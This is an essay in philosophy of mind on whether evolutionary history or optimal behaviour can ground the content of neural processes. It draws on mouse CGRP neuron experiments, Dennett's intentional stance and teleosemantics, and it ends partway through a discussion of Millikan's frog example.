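# Can evolution or optimal behaviour give content to the processes inside a mind?

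## Content, sub-personal processes and what it means to ground them

In the philosophy of mind, the content of a state is what the state is about, or what it presents as being the case. Beliefs and memories have content, such as the belief that spring is coming or a memory of last winter. Neuroscientists also attribute content to single cells, circuits and patterns of activity, which they describe as representing faces, places, prey or value. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about what could justify this. One defence starts with the whole organism. If natural selection explains what an animal does, or if its behaviour is close to optimal for some goal, then perhaps the processes that produce the behaviour have content because of the part they play in it.

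Researchers identify one group of neurons in the parabrachial nucleus, a relay in the brainstem, by a molecule they contain, calcitonin gene-related peptide (CGRP). The subtitle of a review article, *The Parabrachial Nucleus* (2018), describes these neurons as a general alarm, and *A top-down insular cortex circuit crucial for non-nociceptive fear learning* calls them a danger-detection hub. In *Encoding of danger by parabrachial CGRP neurons* (2018), researchers recorded individual cells in live mice. Most of the cells became active when the mouse felt a shock, painful heat or an itch, or received a bacterial substance that makes animals ill. The same cells went quiet while the mouse ate and became active once it was full. They also responded to unfamiliar food and to a tone that had earlier been followed by shocks.

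Pyeon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Parabrachial CGRP neurons modulate active defensive behavior under a naturalistic threat*, put mice in a ring-shaped track with a robot that chased them after a tone. In some mice, they used light to stimulate the CGRP neurons during the chase. The next day, they played the tone alone. Stimulated mice that had been chased at 70 centimetres per second fled about as much as unstimulated mice that had been chased at 90. When the researchers silenced the neurons with a toxin, mice hardly fled at the tone, even though it had been paired with the faster robot.

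The cells respond to many dangerous things and help drive the behaviour that danger calls for, but this may not mean that they signal *danger*. They also respond to a full stomach, which is not much of a threat. They could equally be said to signal unpleasantness, harm to the body, or "stop what you are doing", and each description fits much of the data. If "danger" is the true description, something has to make it true and rule the others out. Otherwise it is just a handy label, like calling a storm angry.

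### Content, vehicle and error

The *vehicle* is the physical state or signal that carries a content. In the mouse the vehicle is presumably a burst of firing, which averaged 58 spikes a second when Pyeon and colleagues pinched the animal's tail. The vehicle need not be the most conspicuous feature of the cells. The neurons are named after the peptide, but *Calcitonin gene related peptide α is dispensable for many danger-related motivational responses* reports that many of the responses in question don't require it. A vehicle can also consist of more than one unit. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a case in which two internal variables of a neural network together represent that two facial expressions are the same. Contents also vary. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), citing the philosopher David Chalmers, lists objects, properties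 and relations among the things that a network's internal states might represent. Danger looks like a relation, since a cat is dangerous to a mouse but not to a horse.

Content brings with it the possibility of error, or *misrepresentation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The neural state is the vehicle, the paper it is aimed at is the target, and *cat* is the content. The error is the mismatch between the target and the content. Many philosophers hold that a state that could never be wrong in this way would not represent anything. The mice may have made such an error when they froze as soon as Pyeon and colleagues stimulated the cells, with no robot, tone or shock present. This was a false alarm only if the content is danger (or something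 like it), which is the question at issue.

An obvious first thought is that the cells are about whatever they carry information about. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, use the standard measure. Let $s$ be the feature of interest, here whether danger is present, and $r$ the neural response. The information they share is the drop in uncertainty about $s$ on learning $r$:

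$$I(s;r) = H(s) - H(s \mid r)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose danger is present half the time, so that $H(s)$ is one bit. A cell that fires whenever there is danger and never otherwise carries the full bit. So does a cell that fires only when all is safe, and nothing in the number marks either of them as mistaken. The measure is also symmetric, $I(s;r) = I(r;s)$, yet nobody thinks that an approaching cat represents the state of a mouse's brainstem.

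*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the point about error with glasses that flip the visual scene. A new wearer reaches left for an object on the right. It is natural to say that the visual system has misrepresented where the object is, although its internal states depend on the scene as reliably as before. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses a related difficulty, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a horse in poor light sets off the neural state that dogs usually set off. Why is this a mistaken detection of a dog rather than a correct detection of a dog-or-a-horse-in-poor-light? The same state also covaries with the light that the dog reflects and with the image on the retina. Philosophers call content *indeterminate* when the facts offered as its grounds fit several contents equally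 well.

Experiments can rule out some candidates for what a neural process represents. Pohl and colleagues imagine a search for neurons that represent the ripeness of apples. If every ripe apple in the study is red, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Researchers can separate the two by adding a variety that stays green when ripe. This method cannot separate features that occur together in every situation the researchers can arrange.

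Baker and colleagues sort the existing uses of "representation" by how strict they are. Some researchers require only that a state carry information. Others also require that the information bear on the system's goals and be in a format that later processes could use. They often test for this with a *probe*, a simple model trained to read a given variable from internal activity. The strictest use requires that later processes actually use the state. Researchers test this by *causal intervention*, changing the state and observing whether behaviour changes as it should if the state has the proposed content. The stimulation and silencing of the parabrachial cells were tests of this kind. Baker and colleagues don't rank any of these notions above the others, and hold that each suits different research.

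### Whole creatures and their parts

When a mouse flees from a robot, the animal flees, but its neurons only fire, triggering other neurons and making muscles contract. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explanations of what people do and feel from psychological explanations at "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system". Working memory shows how the two kinds of explanation fit together. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's 1974 model divides a person's ability to follow directions to the station among several components. One handles visual and spatial information, and another "rehearses" speech-like sounds, a verb for people applied here to part of a person.

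The word "sub-personal" has since acquired three uses, according to Drayson's survey *The personal/subpersonal distinction*. Some authors call a state sub-personal whenever it figures in a theory that divides the person into subsystems, so a belief can be sub-personal if beliefs turn out to be states of some subsystem. Others reserve the word for states that match nothing in everyday psychology, such as the stored grammar that Noam Chomsky attributed to children, or the steps by which the early visual system gets from light intensity to edges. Philosophers of the so-called Pittsburgh school, including John McDowell and Jennifer Hornsby, use it for physiology that involves no psychology. Switching between these meanings can make an argument invalid. Drayson points out that José Bermúdez uses "subpersonal" in the broad sense in one sentence and the narrow sense in the next, then draws a conclusion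 about Fodor's theory of cognition that does not follow from them.

The parabrachial case calls for the part-and-whole reading, on which a *sub-personal process* is a process in a part of a system, such as a neural circuit, as opposed to something the whole creature does or thinks. "Personal" is an awkward word for mice, but Drayson (2024), in *Personal/Subpersonal Distinction*, notes that most cognitive scientists use "person" to mean just an individual or cognitive system, and readily attribute personality traits to a rat. The interface problem is the problem of how explanations of the whole connect with explanations of the parts. Anyone who infers what a mouse's neurons represent from what the mouse does is proposing such a connection, and some philosophers deny that psychological words can apply to the parts at all.

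### Functions, goals and rewards

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise that is useful to doctors, but hearts are for pumping. According to one influential account, this is because ancestral hearts that pumped helped their owners to survive and reproduce, which is why there are hearts today. The thump was merely a by-product of the pumping. The *selected function* of a trait is the effect for which selection favoured it, or favoured earlier traits of its kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Larry Wright with the first developed defence of this idea, in the 1970s. It also gives a stricter version that Karen Neander published in 1991, which requires that the effect contributed to the reproductive success of the organism's ancestors and their kin and thereby caused selection of the underlying genes.

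A trait can have a selected function that it fails to perform. A pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why a doctor can call the gland faulty. A trait need not even perform its function most of the time. *Predator versus Prey*, a study of how locusts evade attacking birds, reports that escape mechanisms in many investigations succeed about half the time or less. A trait can also lose a function. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but penguins' flippers are no longer for flying. Some philosophers also count learning as a kind of selection. *Teleosemantics* is the family of theories on which content depends on the functions of the mechanisms that produce or use a state.

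An *optimality explanation* accounts for behaviour as the best available way to achieve some goal under stated constraints. For example, a bird leaves a half-stripped bush because, with the next bush a minute's flight away, leaving now brings in the most berries per hour. If the goal or the constraints change, a different behaviour may be best. Which internal state is optimal also depends on the goal and the constraints. Baker and colleagues mention some theories on which the best state holds only the information a task requires, others on which it codes information economically, and others on which it represents whole probability distributions.

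*Utility maximisation* is more specific. A creature maximises utility if its choices fit a single scale of value, so that among the available actions $a$ it takes the one with the highest

$$\sum_{o} p(o \mid a)\,u(o)$$

which is the value $u$ of each possible outcome $o$, weighted by how probable the action makes it. A forager for whom every seed is worth the same will take an even chance of eight seeds over three seeds for certain, because the gamble is worth four.

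The remaining two terms come mostly from machine learning. A *policy* is the rule, learned or innate, that describes what a system does in each situation, such as "freeze if the predator is far off and run if it is close". A *reward function* is the rule that scores outcomes, such as one point for reaching the exit and minus one for getting caught. Engineers train a learning system to score highly on it. The reward function may exist only in the training program, and it is an open question whether anything inside the trained system corresponds to it.

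### Three claims about grounding

Suppose selection did favour ancestral mice whose parabrachial cells fired in dangerous circumstances. What would that have to do with the content of the cells today?

The *constitutive* claim is that selection, or optimality, makes a state have its content. On the selection version, the cells are about danger because of their history, much as a banknote is genuine because of where it came from, even if a forgery looks identical. We can test this version by imagining creatures with the same present organisation but different histories, and asking whether their states should differ in content. The claim would gain support if history singled out one content where the present facts leave several, and if we could use it to identify errors in firing sensibly. It would lose support if history were just as ambiguous as the present facts, or if a creature with no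 such history plainly had thoughts and perceptions. The optimality version would face a problem if a state kept its content while the behaviour it contributed to was far from the best available.

Tree rings are excellent evidence of a tree's age, and they do not make the tree old. The *evidential* claim gives selection or optimality that kind of standing: it is a clue to the content, whatever the content consists in. Like any clue, it favours one hypothesis over another only so far as it is more to be expected on the one than on the other. If cells for danger and cells for unpleasantness would have served ancestral mice equally well, then

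$$\frac{P(\text{history} \mid \text{danger})}{P(\text{history} \mid \text{unpleasantness})} = 1$$

and the history is no help in choosing between them. What would support the evidential claim is a record of contents guessed from function and then borne out by independent checks, causal interventions above all. A run of systems with a known history or near-optimal behaviour, whose internal states turned out to represent something other than the guess, would undermine it. The claim also needs a partner, since some other account has to say what content is before anything can be evidence of it.

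The *instrumental* claim is only that the ascription is useful. Pyeon and colleagues reasoned that a true general alarm ought to promote active defence as well as freezing, depending on the threat. Stimulating the cells during training led to more fleeing when the threat was the robot and more freezing when it was a shock to the feet. The label was useful because it led to a prediction that the experiment confirmed. Someone who thinks there is no fact about what the cells represent can accept all of that. Dennett's *intentional stance*, which predicts a system's behaviour by assuming that it acts rationally on the beliefs and desires it ought to have, is also, first of all, a tool for prediction. An ascription stops being useful if a purely physiological description predicts as much with less effort, or if researchers who rely on the label keep looking for effects that fail to appear.

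Drayson describes the wider disagreement as one between realists, who think researchers discover what a neural structure represents, and instrumentalists, who treat theories about what it represents as tools. Baker and colleagues suspect that the question of whether brains *really* have representations matters much less when there are so many notions of representation. They would still ask whether a brain really has the structure that a given notion requires.

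### A history and a pattern

The phrase "selection or optimality" conflates two different explanations, natural selection and utility maximisation. Natural selection is a historical process in which variants arose in a population, some left more descendants than others, and today's creatures inherited the result. Utility maximisation is a pattern in the choices a creature makes, or would make, now, and that pattern could have arisen in many ways.

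A creature's choices could fit a utility function even if the creature had no evolutionary history. Landau and Keren recount Donald Davidson's thought experiment about Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being that forms by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. If the original's choices fit a utility function, so do the duplicate's, from its first moment. Yet the duplicate has no ancestors, and its heart has no selected function. A program that an engineer writes to calculate expected utilities is a more ordinary example.

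A rule can also be a product of selection without producing choices that fit a utility function. An animal might inherit a rule for choosing food that leads it to take berries over seeds, seeds over grubs, and grubs over berries. Selection may well have favoured that rule if it is quick and its mistakes do little harm. But no utility function over the three foods can describe the animal's choices, because it would need $u(\text{berries}) > u(\text{seeds}) > u(\text{grubs}) > u(\text{berries})$.

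The two explanations also depend on different facts. Moving a mouse to a strange cage may disrupt the pattern in its choices within an hour, but it doesn't change the mouse's ancestry. Selection favours variants that leave more descendants, whereas a utility function need not take descendants into account, so someone who has taken a vow of celibacy may still be maximising utility.

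## The argument from the whole organism to its parts

An evolutionary biologist might explain why mice run from large, fast objects by pointing out that the mice that ran left more descendants. A decision theorist might say that running is the best a mouse can do if it wants to stay alive. Neither has to mention a neuron. The argument that leads from explanations like these to the content of neural processes has three premises and a conclusion:

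1. Natural selection or utility maximisation explains what the whole organism does.
2. Anyone who gives that explanation has to mention information that the organism has and goals that it pursues.
3. A lower-level science, such as neuroscience, identifies the process that produces the behaviour.
4. Therefore, scientists may describe that process by the information it carries or the goal it serves.

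Selection favoured fleeing from danger. The mice fled from the robot because they took it to be dangerous and had an interest in staying unhurt. Neuroscientists find that the CGRP neurons help to produce the fleeing, so they may say that those neurons signal danger.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not seem to follow. The information belongs to the mouse in premise 2 but to its cells in the conclusion. Premise 3 is only that the cells cause the behaviour. Many other things, such as the blood supply to the legs, also cause it without carrying information about danger.

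Most of the material for the argument comes from Dennett, who worked on it from his student days until the early 1980s. During that time he changed his mind about how the whole organism is related to its parts.

### Adding content to a physical description

In his 1965 Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Mind and the Brain*, Dennett set out to describe mental life in wholly physical terms, including how states inside the brain could be about things. He rejected the strict behaviourist approach of talking only about what people and animals visibly do. He remarked that a physics on those lines would reduce brittleness to facts about when things break and ignore the structure of crystals.

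The thesis became *Content and Consciousness*. In the book, the brain scientist first describes the brain without mentioning meaning, as receptors setting off cells that make muscles contract. The scientist then gives content to a brain state by tracing what stimulation causes it and what behaviour it leads to, and asking what the state would have to be about for that behaviour to be appropriate. If a cat's approach causes a state in a mouse's brain and that state makes the mouse run away, something like *cat coming* is a good candidate. If the state only made the mouse sneeze, there would be little reason to give it that content, however reliably cats produced it.

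Much depends on what counts as "appropriate". Dennett held that an electrical state in a computer has only the significance that builders and programmers give it when they link it to inputs and outputs. Nobody programmed the mouse, so he looked to evolution, and to something like evolution inside the brain. In a foreword to Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard's *Content and Consciousness Revisited* (2015), a collection of essays on the book, he recalled that when he asked a medical student what brains were made of, it struck him at once that networks of neurons could learn by a sort of evolutionary process. Connections would last only if they led to useful behaviour. Signals could then come to have appropriate effects without a "librarian" in the head sorting them by meaning.

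In a passage that Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard reproduce, Dennett called the contents that a scientist assigns in this way "a heuristic overlay on the extensional theory". The extensional theory is the physical one, which contains no meanings. An overlay is like the labels on a wiring diagram, which help an engineer see what the arrangement is for but don't affect how the current flows. Dennett contrasted an overlay with an intervening variable, which a theory needs to get from the stimulus to the response. His view seems close to the instrumental claim about content, but it isn't quite the pure version, because the labels have to fit facts about where a state comes from and what it leads to, and a scientist can get those facts wrong.

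Dennett also thought that the labels could not be very precise. If a dog sees a steak, drools and eats it, the behaviour does not show whether the state behind it means *steak*, *meat*, *food* or *eat this*. He saw no reason why a dog's brain should divide up the world in the same way as an English dictionary. Any English label will probably include distinctions that the dog does not make, or miss some that it does. "Danger" is a similarly imprecise label for the CGRP neurons, which also respond to a full stomach.

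### A chess computer and a distant planet

The 1969 recipe starts with the brain and works outwards, whereas *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) starts with the behaviour of the whole. Dennett considered someone playing chess against a computer who wants to predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, the player would trace the energy of each input through the circuits to the printed move, which would work in principle but be hopelessly laborious. From the *design stance*, the player would follow the steps of the program, assuming that every part works as designed. The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way.

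The player can still predict the computer's move by working out the best one, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the information the computer has. This is the intentional stance. The information may include facts about the opponent, such as an inability to see four moves ahead or a weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. "Rational" here means only optimally designed for some goals under some constraints, so the player is using an optimality explanation to predict the move. Dennett thought it was a mistake to worry about whether the computer *really* has beliefs. Someone who speaks of its "information-store" instead will make the same predictions.

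Engineers gave the chess computer its goals. Dennett's second example was a distant planet whose inhabitants move about, multiply and decay but could differ from us in any other way. They might sense the world by radar, for example. If natural selection has been at work there, a visitor can expect the creatures to respond to common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce. The visitor first identifies what threatens and sustains the creatures, given their bodies. This suggests which goals they ought to have, what information would help them pursue those goals, and which actions would suit a given situation. The visitor can then ascribe beliefs and desires to the creatures and start to predict what they will do.

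Dennett acknowledged that this method is circular. A man's standing under a tree is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and the evidence that he wants to stay dry depends on what he believes. Dennett named three constraints on the method. The creatures' demonstrable needs for survival limit the desires that a visitor can sensibly ascribe, and the ascriptions have to fit the regularities in the creatures' behaviour. The third constraint is the assumption of optimal design, which Dennett described as "grounded in faith in natural selection" and which lets the visitor infer beliefs from needs and behaviour. Critics dispute whether selection makes creatures rational, and even a perfectly rational creature's behaviour may fit several combinations of beliefs and desires.

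Premise 2, that an explanation of behaviour has to mention information and goals, is plausible only for behaviour that adjusts to circumstances. A polar bear's thick fur is also a product of selection, but we can explain it without saying that the fur knows about the cold. Dennett gave good examples of behaviour that does adjust, in arguing against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. Imagine a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose. If we move the bar an inch further away, we expect the mouse to take a fifth step, not to jab its nose into empty air. Or imagine a man who earns a reward whenever he presses the button under the longer of two pictures. We then show him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. If he had learned to respond to real length, the illusion would not affect him. Dennett reported no trials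 of either kind, but it is hard to doubt that the mouse would take the extra step and the man would choose the line that looks longer. To say what the man has learned, we have to mention how long the lines *seem* to him.

This defends premise 2, but it doesn't establish anything about the processes inside the mind. Dennett said he would bet good money that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He expected the same of any Martians we could talk to. The prediction works because mathematicians are good at arithmetic and want to get the answer right. They might recall a table or add up five sevens, and he would win the bet either way. Dennett concluded that the success of such a prediction can't confirm or disconfirm "any particular pictures of the system's design".

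So he rejected the most direct inference from the premises to the conclusion, but he still recommended attributing content to the organism's inner processes as a research method. Anyone who calls an event in the brain a signal or a command, he wrote, "takes out a loan of intelligence", because a signal is useless unless something can read it. The description is provisional until the researcher finds a mechanism that does the reader's job without understanding anything. If no such mechanism turns up, the theory still relies on an intelligent reader inside the brain and has not explained that reader's intelligence.

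### One theory for the whole and one for the mechanism

In *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* (1981), Dennett assigned the whole creature and its insides to two different theories. The theory of the whole creature, *intentional system theory*, describes what a rational system would believe, want and do. It has more in common with decision theory and game theory than with biology. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, lists the rules of thumb Dennett proposed using until someone works the theory out. A system has the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses, what it needs to know and its past. It has the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs and the practical ways of meeting them. It does what would be rational for something with those beliefs and desires.

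*Sub-personal cognitive psychology* studies how a system is organised internally and what sort of program it runs. Dennett regarded the brain as a syntactic device, which responds to the physical features of its signals and has no access to what they mean. A neuron, for example, reacts to the chemicals that reach it and to when and where they arrive, whatever the signal is about. The theory has to explain how such a device can behave as if it were sensitive to meaning. Dennett expected the answer to be a "bag of tricks" that works well enough in the circumstances the creature usually meets.

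The labour is divided as it is between arithmetic and engineering in explaining a cash register. Arithmetic determines what the register ought to print, whether it is made of gears or chips. An engineer explains how a particular register produces that result. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the engineering, but the engineer needs the arithmetic to tell which processes inside the register are part of the calculation and which are just heat and noise.

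Dennett also gave the beliefs in intentional system theory a different status from the things that a scientist expects to find inside a system. He borrowed the terms *abstracta* and *illata* from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. A chair's centre of gravity is an abstractum. We can use it to calculate when the chair will tip over, but we can't find it by taking the chair apart. Illata are things that really exist according to a theory, such as electrons. Dennett said that beliefs were abstracta. It seems to follow that a neuroscientist who looks for the mouse's belief that the robot is dangerous is looking for the wrong kind of thing.

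Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Daniel C. Dennet's Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, describes Dennett's proposal as a reduction in two stages, from everyday talk of beliefs to intentional system theory and from there to the sub-personal theory. He complains that Dennett gives no practical guidance on carrying out either stage. The complaint is fair about the second stage, which would have to support the argument's conclusion. "Rational creatures in this position would know about the cat" is a specification for a brain, but it does not settle which part of the brain meets it, or whether any single part does.

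### Ruth and Sally

Stich uses Dennett's own example of two robots, from *Brainstorms* (1978), to explain how much the intentional stance leaves open. Engineers build both robots so that no one using this stance could tell them from a woman named Mary. The first, Ruth, has inner processes that match Mary's as closely as you like, though the materials may differ. The second, Sally, runs a program that gives the same outputs for the same inputs but computes them quite differently. If Mary believes that the shop shuts at six, we can ascribe the same belief to Ruth and Sally and predict the actions of all three equally well. But something in Ruth may correspond to Mary's belief while nothing in Sally does.

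A simpler pair of robots makes it easier to see what might differ. Both have to step out of the way of a ball. The first has two cameras, which it uses to measure the ball's distance $d$ and speed $v$, and it divides one by the other to find the time until impact. The second has one camera and measures only the angle $\theta$ that the ball takes up in its view, and how fast that angle is growing. For a ball of width $w$ coming straight at the camera at a steady speed, $\theta$ is roughly $w/d$ while the ball is some way off, and so

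$$\frac{\theta}{d\theta/dt} \approx \frac{w/d}{wv/d^2} = \frac{d}{v}$$

If the ball is 20 metres away and moving at 5 metres per second, both robots calculate that it will hit in four seconds. Both step aside in time, and an observer could say that either one knows when the ball will hit. The second robot has no state that stands for distance, because the distance has cancelled out. An observer might still naturally say that either robot knows how far away the ball is, and this would not make the observer's predictions any worse.

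Mistakes would reveal the difference. If someone inflates a balloon in front of the robots, the first will stay where it is and the second will jump out of the way. Dennett likewise allowed that Sally's errors and delays might not match Mary's. The intentional stance helps least with this kind of evidence, because taking it means assuming that the system gets things right.

Stich counts the view's lack of commitment about what goes on inside us as one of its main attractions. You and I probably don't run the same program, and it would be absurd if a psychologist could show, by discovering this, that we don't both believe that snow is white. But if nothing we find inside Sally could count against her having her belief about the shop, then the fact that she has it gives us no reason to expect anything in particular inside her. De Brigard (2015) makes a more general point in *What Was I Thinking?*.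 He argues that realists and anti-realists about belief both assumed that if it is true that someone believes something, this has direct implications for what beliefs are. He thinks the assumption is false, and that Dennett had hinted as much in 1969. One of Dennett's examples was the word "sake". It can be true that you did something for your sister's sake without there being any such object as a sake.

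The argument therefore needs another premise between the third and the conclusion. A strong candidate comes from Jerry Fodor, who held that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a sentence in an inner code, the language of thought. In that case the mouse's belief would be a definite physical item and neuroscientists could hope to find it. If Fodor were right, Sally could share all of Mary's beliefs only if she had the inner sentences to go with them. Dennett thought it unlikely that people and animals store their beliefs one by one in this way. The step inward can make do with something weaker:

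3a. The process has states that vary with some circumstance that matters to the organism, and those states affect the organism's behaviour in ways that suit the circumstance.

This restates the 1969 recipe as a claim that could be false of a particular process. The claim holds for distance in the first robot but not the second, and for time to impact in both. It also rules out the blood supply to the mouse's legs, which the mouse needs to run but which does not by itself carry information to the rest of its body about whether a cat is there.

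An experimenter can check most of 3a by recording from cells and stimulating them, but premises 1 and 2 are still needed for the word "suit". The physiology doesn't establish that running is a *good* response to a cat. We also have to know that the animal is a mouse and that cats eat mice. The explanation of the whole organism supplies the standard for a good response, and the experiments on the process show whether its states help the animal meet that standard.

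Premise 3a gives scientists a reason to assign content to a process, but it still often leaves them with several contents to choose from. The activity of the CGRP neurons, for example, varies with danger and has effects that suit danger, and much the same is true of harm to the body.

### Dividing a task among simpler sub-agents

Descartes warned readers of his work on vision not to assume that a second pair of eyes inside the brain looks at the images from the retina. We risk a similar mistake when we talk about content in the brain. If a cell in a mouse's brain signals danger, it seems that something must receive the signal and understand it. But if the receiver is as clever as the mouse, we have not explained how the mouse does anything, and we would need to look inside the receiver for another receiver, and so on without end.

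In an essay on artificial intelligence in *Brainstorms*, Dennett answered that the receivers can get stupider. A programmer begins with a task that seems to require intelligence, such as playing chess, and divides it among sub-agents with narrower jobs. One might propose moves, another might work out the consequences of each, and a third might score the resulting positions. The programmer then divides up each of those jobs. To score a position, one unit counts the pieces of each kind, another multiplies each count by the value of that kind of piece, and another adds up the results. Adding takes only a few circuits made of on-off switches, so the explanation doesn't have to assume that a switch understands chess or even addition.

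At each stage the programmer uses words that suggest a mind ("propose", "work out"), then at the next stage shows how something with less of a mind could do the job. This explains the intelligence that the earlier description assumed. It doesn't lead to an endless regress, because each sub-agent needs less intelligence than the one it belongs to. The method is also respectable outside computing. The psychologists who divided working memory into components did something similar when they put one component in charge of rehearsing sounds.

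A sceptic could say that this method dispenses with content. Once the engineer has described every switch, the machine's moves follow, and there seems to be no further need to say that one unit scores positions. Perhaps that description was useful only while the engineer was working out the design. The best reply is that a list of switches can't capture some facts about the machine. Suppose the unit treats a queen as worth no more than a pawn. Its circuits may add and multiply perfectly, but it judges chess positions terribly, and only someone who knows what the unit is for can say what has gone wrong. This reply depends on the unit having a job within a larger task, and therefore on there being some standard for the task as a whole. It supports describing the parts by what they do for the whole, but it does little to show that the unit has content in the sense in which a chess player has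 thoughts.

A task can also be divided among a system's parts in more than one way. The two robots divide the job of dodging a ball differently but do it equally well, and their performance differs only when the ball is replaced with a balloon. A theorist who works out a division of labour for fleeing from predators has described one way a mouse could work, but whether real mice work that way depends on what their cells do.

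### The objection that only persons have content

Some philosophers think the attempt to give content to processes inside a mind rests on a confusion. People, and perhaps mice, see, believe and want things, but on this view their parts can't. Max Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Peter Hacker, a philosopher, call the mistake the *mereological fallacy*, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they argue that it makes no sense to say that a brain believes or interprets anything. Their argument is about meaning. We learn to apply such words to creatures that look about, hesitate and act, and a brain does none of these things. McDowell is more accommodating. He allows cognitive scientists to treat inner states *as if* they had content, and thinks this can help explain how an animal manages to be in touch with its surroundings. But he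 thinks only the animal is literally in touch with anything.

Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub-personal*, finds support for a related objection in Dennett's own early work. When you get on a bus because you think it goes to Westminster, your thought shows why getting on was reasonable. An account of nerves and muscles doesn't show this. Hornsby contrasts this case with the pressure of a gas, which physicists can explain again at a lower level by the motion of its molecules. She denies that anyone could do the same for a person's reasons, because an account of the brain leaves out the person, and so leaves out what we were trying to understand.

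Dennett's 1969 book contains passages that support Hornsby. Bermúdez, in *Philosophy of Psychology* (2006), describes the book's example of locating a pain. Nerves carry information to the brain about where the damage is, but Dennett denied that this answers the question of how a person can tell where it hurts. In his view, people just can tell, and talking about nerves changes the subject. Hornsby thinks that Dennett was right about this and that he later abandoned the view.

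Hornsby may be right about the change, but the early Dennett allowed for content in the brain. The preface to his thesis describes a physical theory of the content of "neural states and events", and in the 2015 foreword he said he had wanted a theory of content "at the subpersonal level". He seems to have held from the start that brain states have a content of their own and that this content doesn't explain a person's reasons. Hornsby's conclusion is also narrower than it may first appear. She says her position does not interfere with the projects of sub-personal psychology, but she objects to treating their results as an explanation of why someone did a reasonable thing.

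The objection may not apply to mice. Hornsby suggests in a note that the behaviour of non-human animals calls for a different kind of explanation from a person's, and that distinguishing the animal from its parts would have a different point. Dennett would have disagreed. In 1971 he gave the example of a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, and held that we all predict its choice from what it believes and wants. But if Hornsby is right, we can't object to saying that a mouse's neurons signal danger on the grounds that the mouse has reasons which this description leaves out.

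Defenders of sub-personal content usually answer that they are using a different notion of content. When a neuroscientist says that a cell signals danger, she means something like premise 3a, perhaps with a requirement that the cell can get things wrong, and not that the cell is worried. This kind of content does not involve understanding or having reasons. Defenders justify it by what it explains, such as why a mouse with damage to certain cells can still run but is no longer inclined to run from threats. Scientists often give an everyday word a narrower meaning, as physicists did with "work".

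This seems to be a good answer to Bennett and Hacker, but it creates a problem for the argument. In premise 2, "information" meant what the organism knows or believes, and Dennett was explicit that it had to mean at least that. He wrote that a man who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but reads no English possesses the information in it in some sense, but not in the sense that matters when we predict what he will do. If cells have information only in a thinner sense, then the argument uses the word in two senses, and it doesn't follow that the cells have the mouse's information.

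The argument can be repaired by dropping the assumption that the parts inherit their content from the whole. On the revised argument, the mouse's knowledge that a cat is nearby is separate from the content of its neurons. The neurons have content because they meet the condition in 3a, and the explanation of the whole organism is needed only to determine which effects suit which circumstances. Cells that help the mouse escape from cats suit its need to stay alive. But a tame mouse may most need to stay calm when a hand reaches into its cage, and the same cells may make it bolt. Whether they are then giving a false alarm or doing what they are for depends on whether the standard comes from the mouse's present needs or its ancestors' needs.

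## Content from selected functions

In teleosemantics, whether a process inside an animal makes a mistake depends on what such processes were selected for in its ancestors. That doesn't yet settle whether the tame mouse's cells make a mistake when they set it running from a hand, because the selection can be described in more than one way. If selection favoured such cells for setting off flight from large, fast things, they have worked correctly. If it favoured them for setting off flight from predators, the hand has caused a false alarm. Much of the debate about teleosemantics is over which description should count.

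The repaired argument from the whole organism gave scientists a reason to assign content to a process. Teleosemantics is a theory of what gives the process its content. According to teleosemantics, a state in the mouse's brain is about predators because of what earlier states of that type did for the mice that had them, and it would be about predators even if no scientist ever studied mice. The theory applies directly to the brain state, so nobody has to decide first what the mouse knows or wants.

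On Neander's 1991 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, your heart's selected function, or *proper function*, is whatever earlier hearts did that helped your ancestors and their kin reproduce, and so led selection to favour the genes behind hearts. If your heart stopped, its function would still be to pump blood, because that function depends on what earlier hearts did.

Defenders of teleosemantics hope to use this kind of failure to explain mistaken perceptions and false beliefs. They regard such failures and errors as matters of fact, in the sense that calling a heart faulty doesn't mean anyone ought to mend it. But a kidney also has a proper function without being about anything, so a theory of content has to add something to the definition of proper function.

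### The frog and the pellet

A frog snaps its tongue at small, dark things that move across its field of view. These are usually flies, but the frog will also swallow a lead pellet tossed past it. When it does, is the state in its visual system that triggered the snap mistaken?

The philosopher Ruth Millikan bases a signal's content on what its user needs. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. The slapping beaver is the signal's *producer* and the diving beavers are its *consumers*. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the set of motor mechanisms that catch prey. To find the content, we identify what selection favoured the consumer for, which is feeding the frog, and ask what the signal had to correspond to on the past occasions when the consumer succeeded in feeding frogs. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so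 the content is *there is frog food here now*. The signal is mistaken when it sets off a snap at a pellet.

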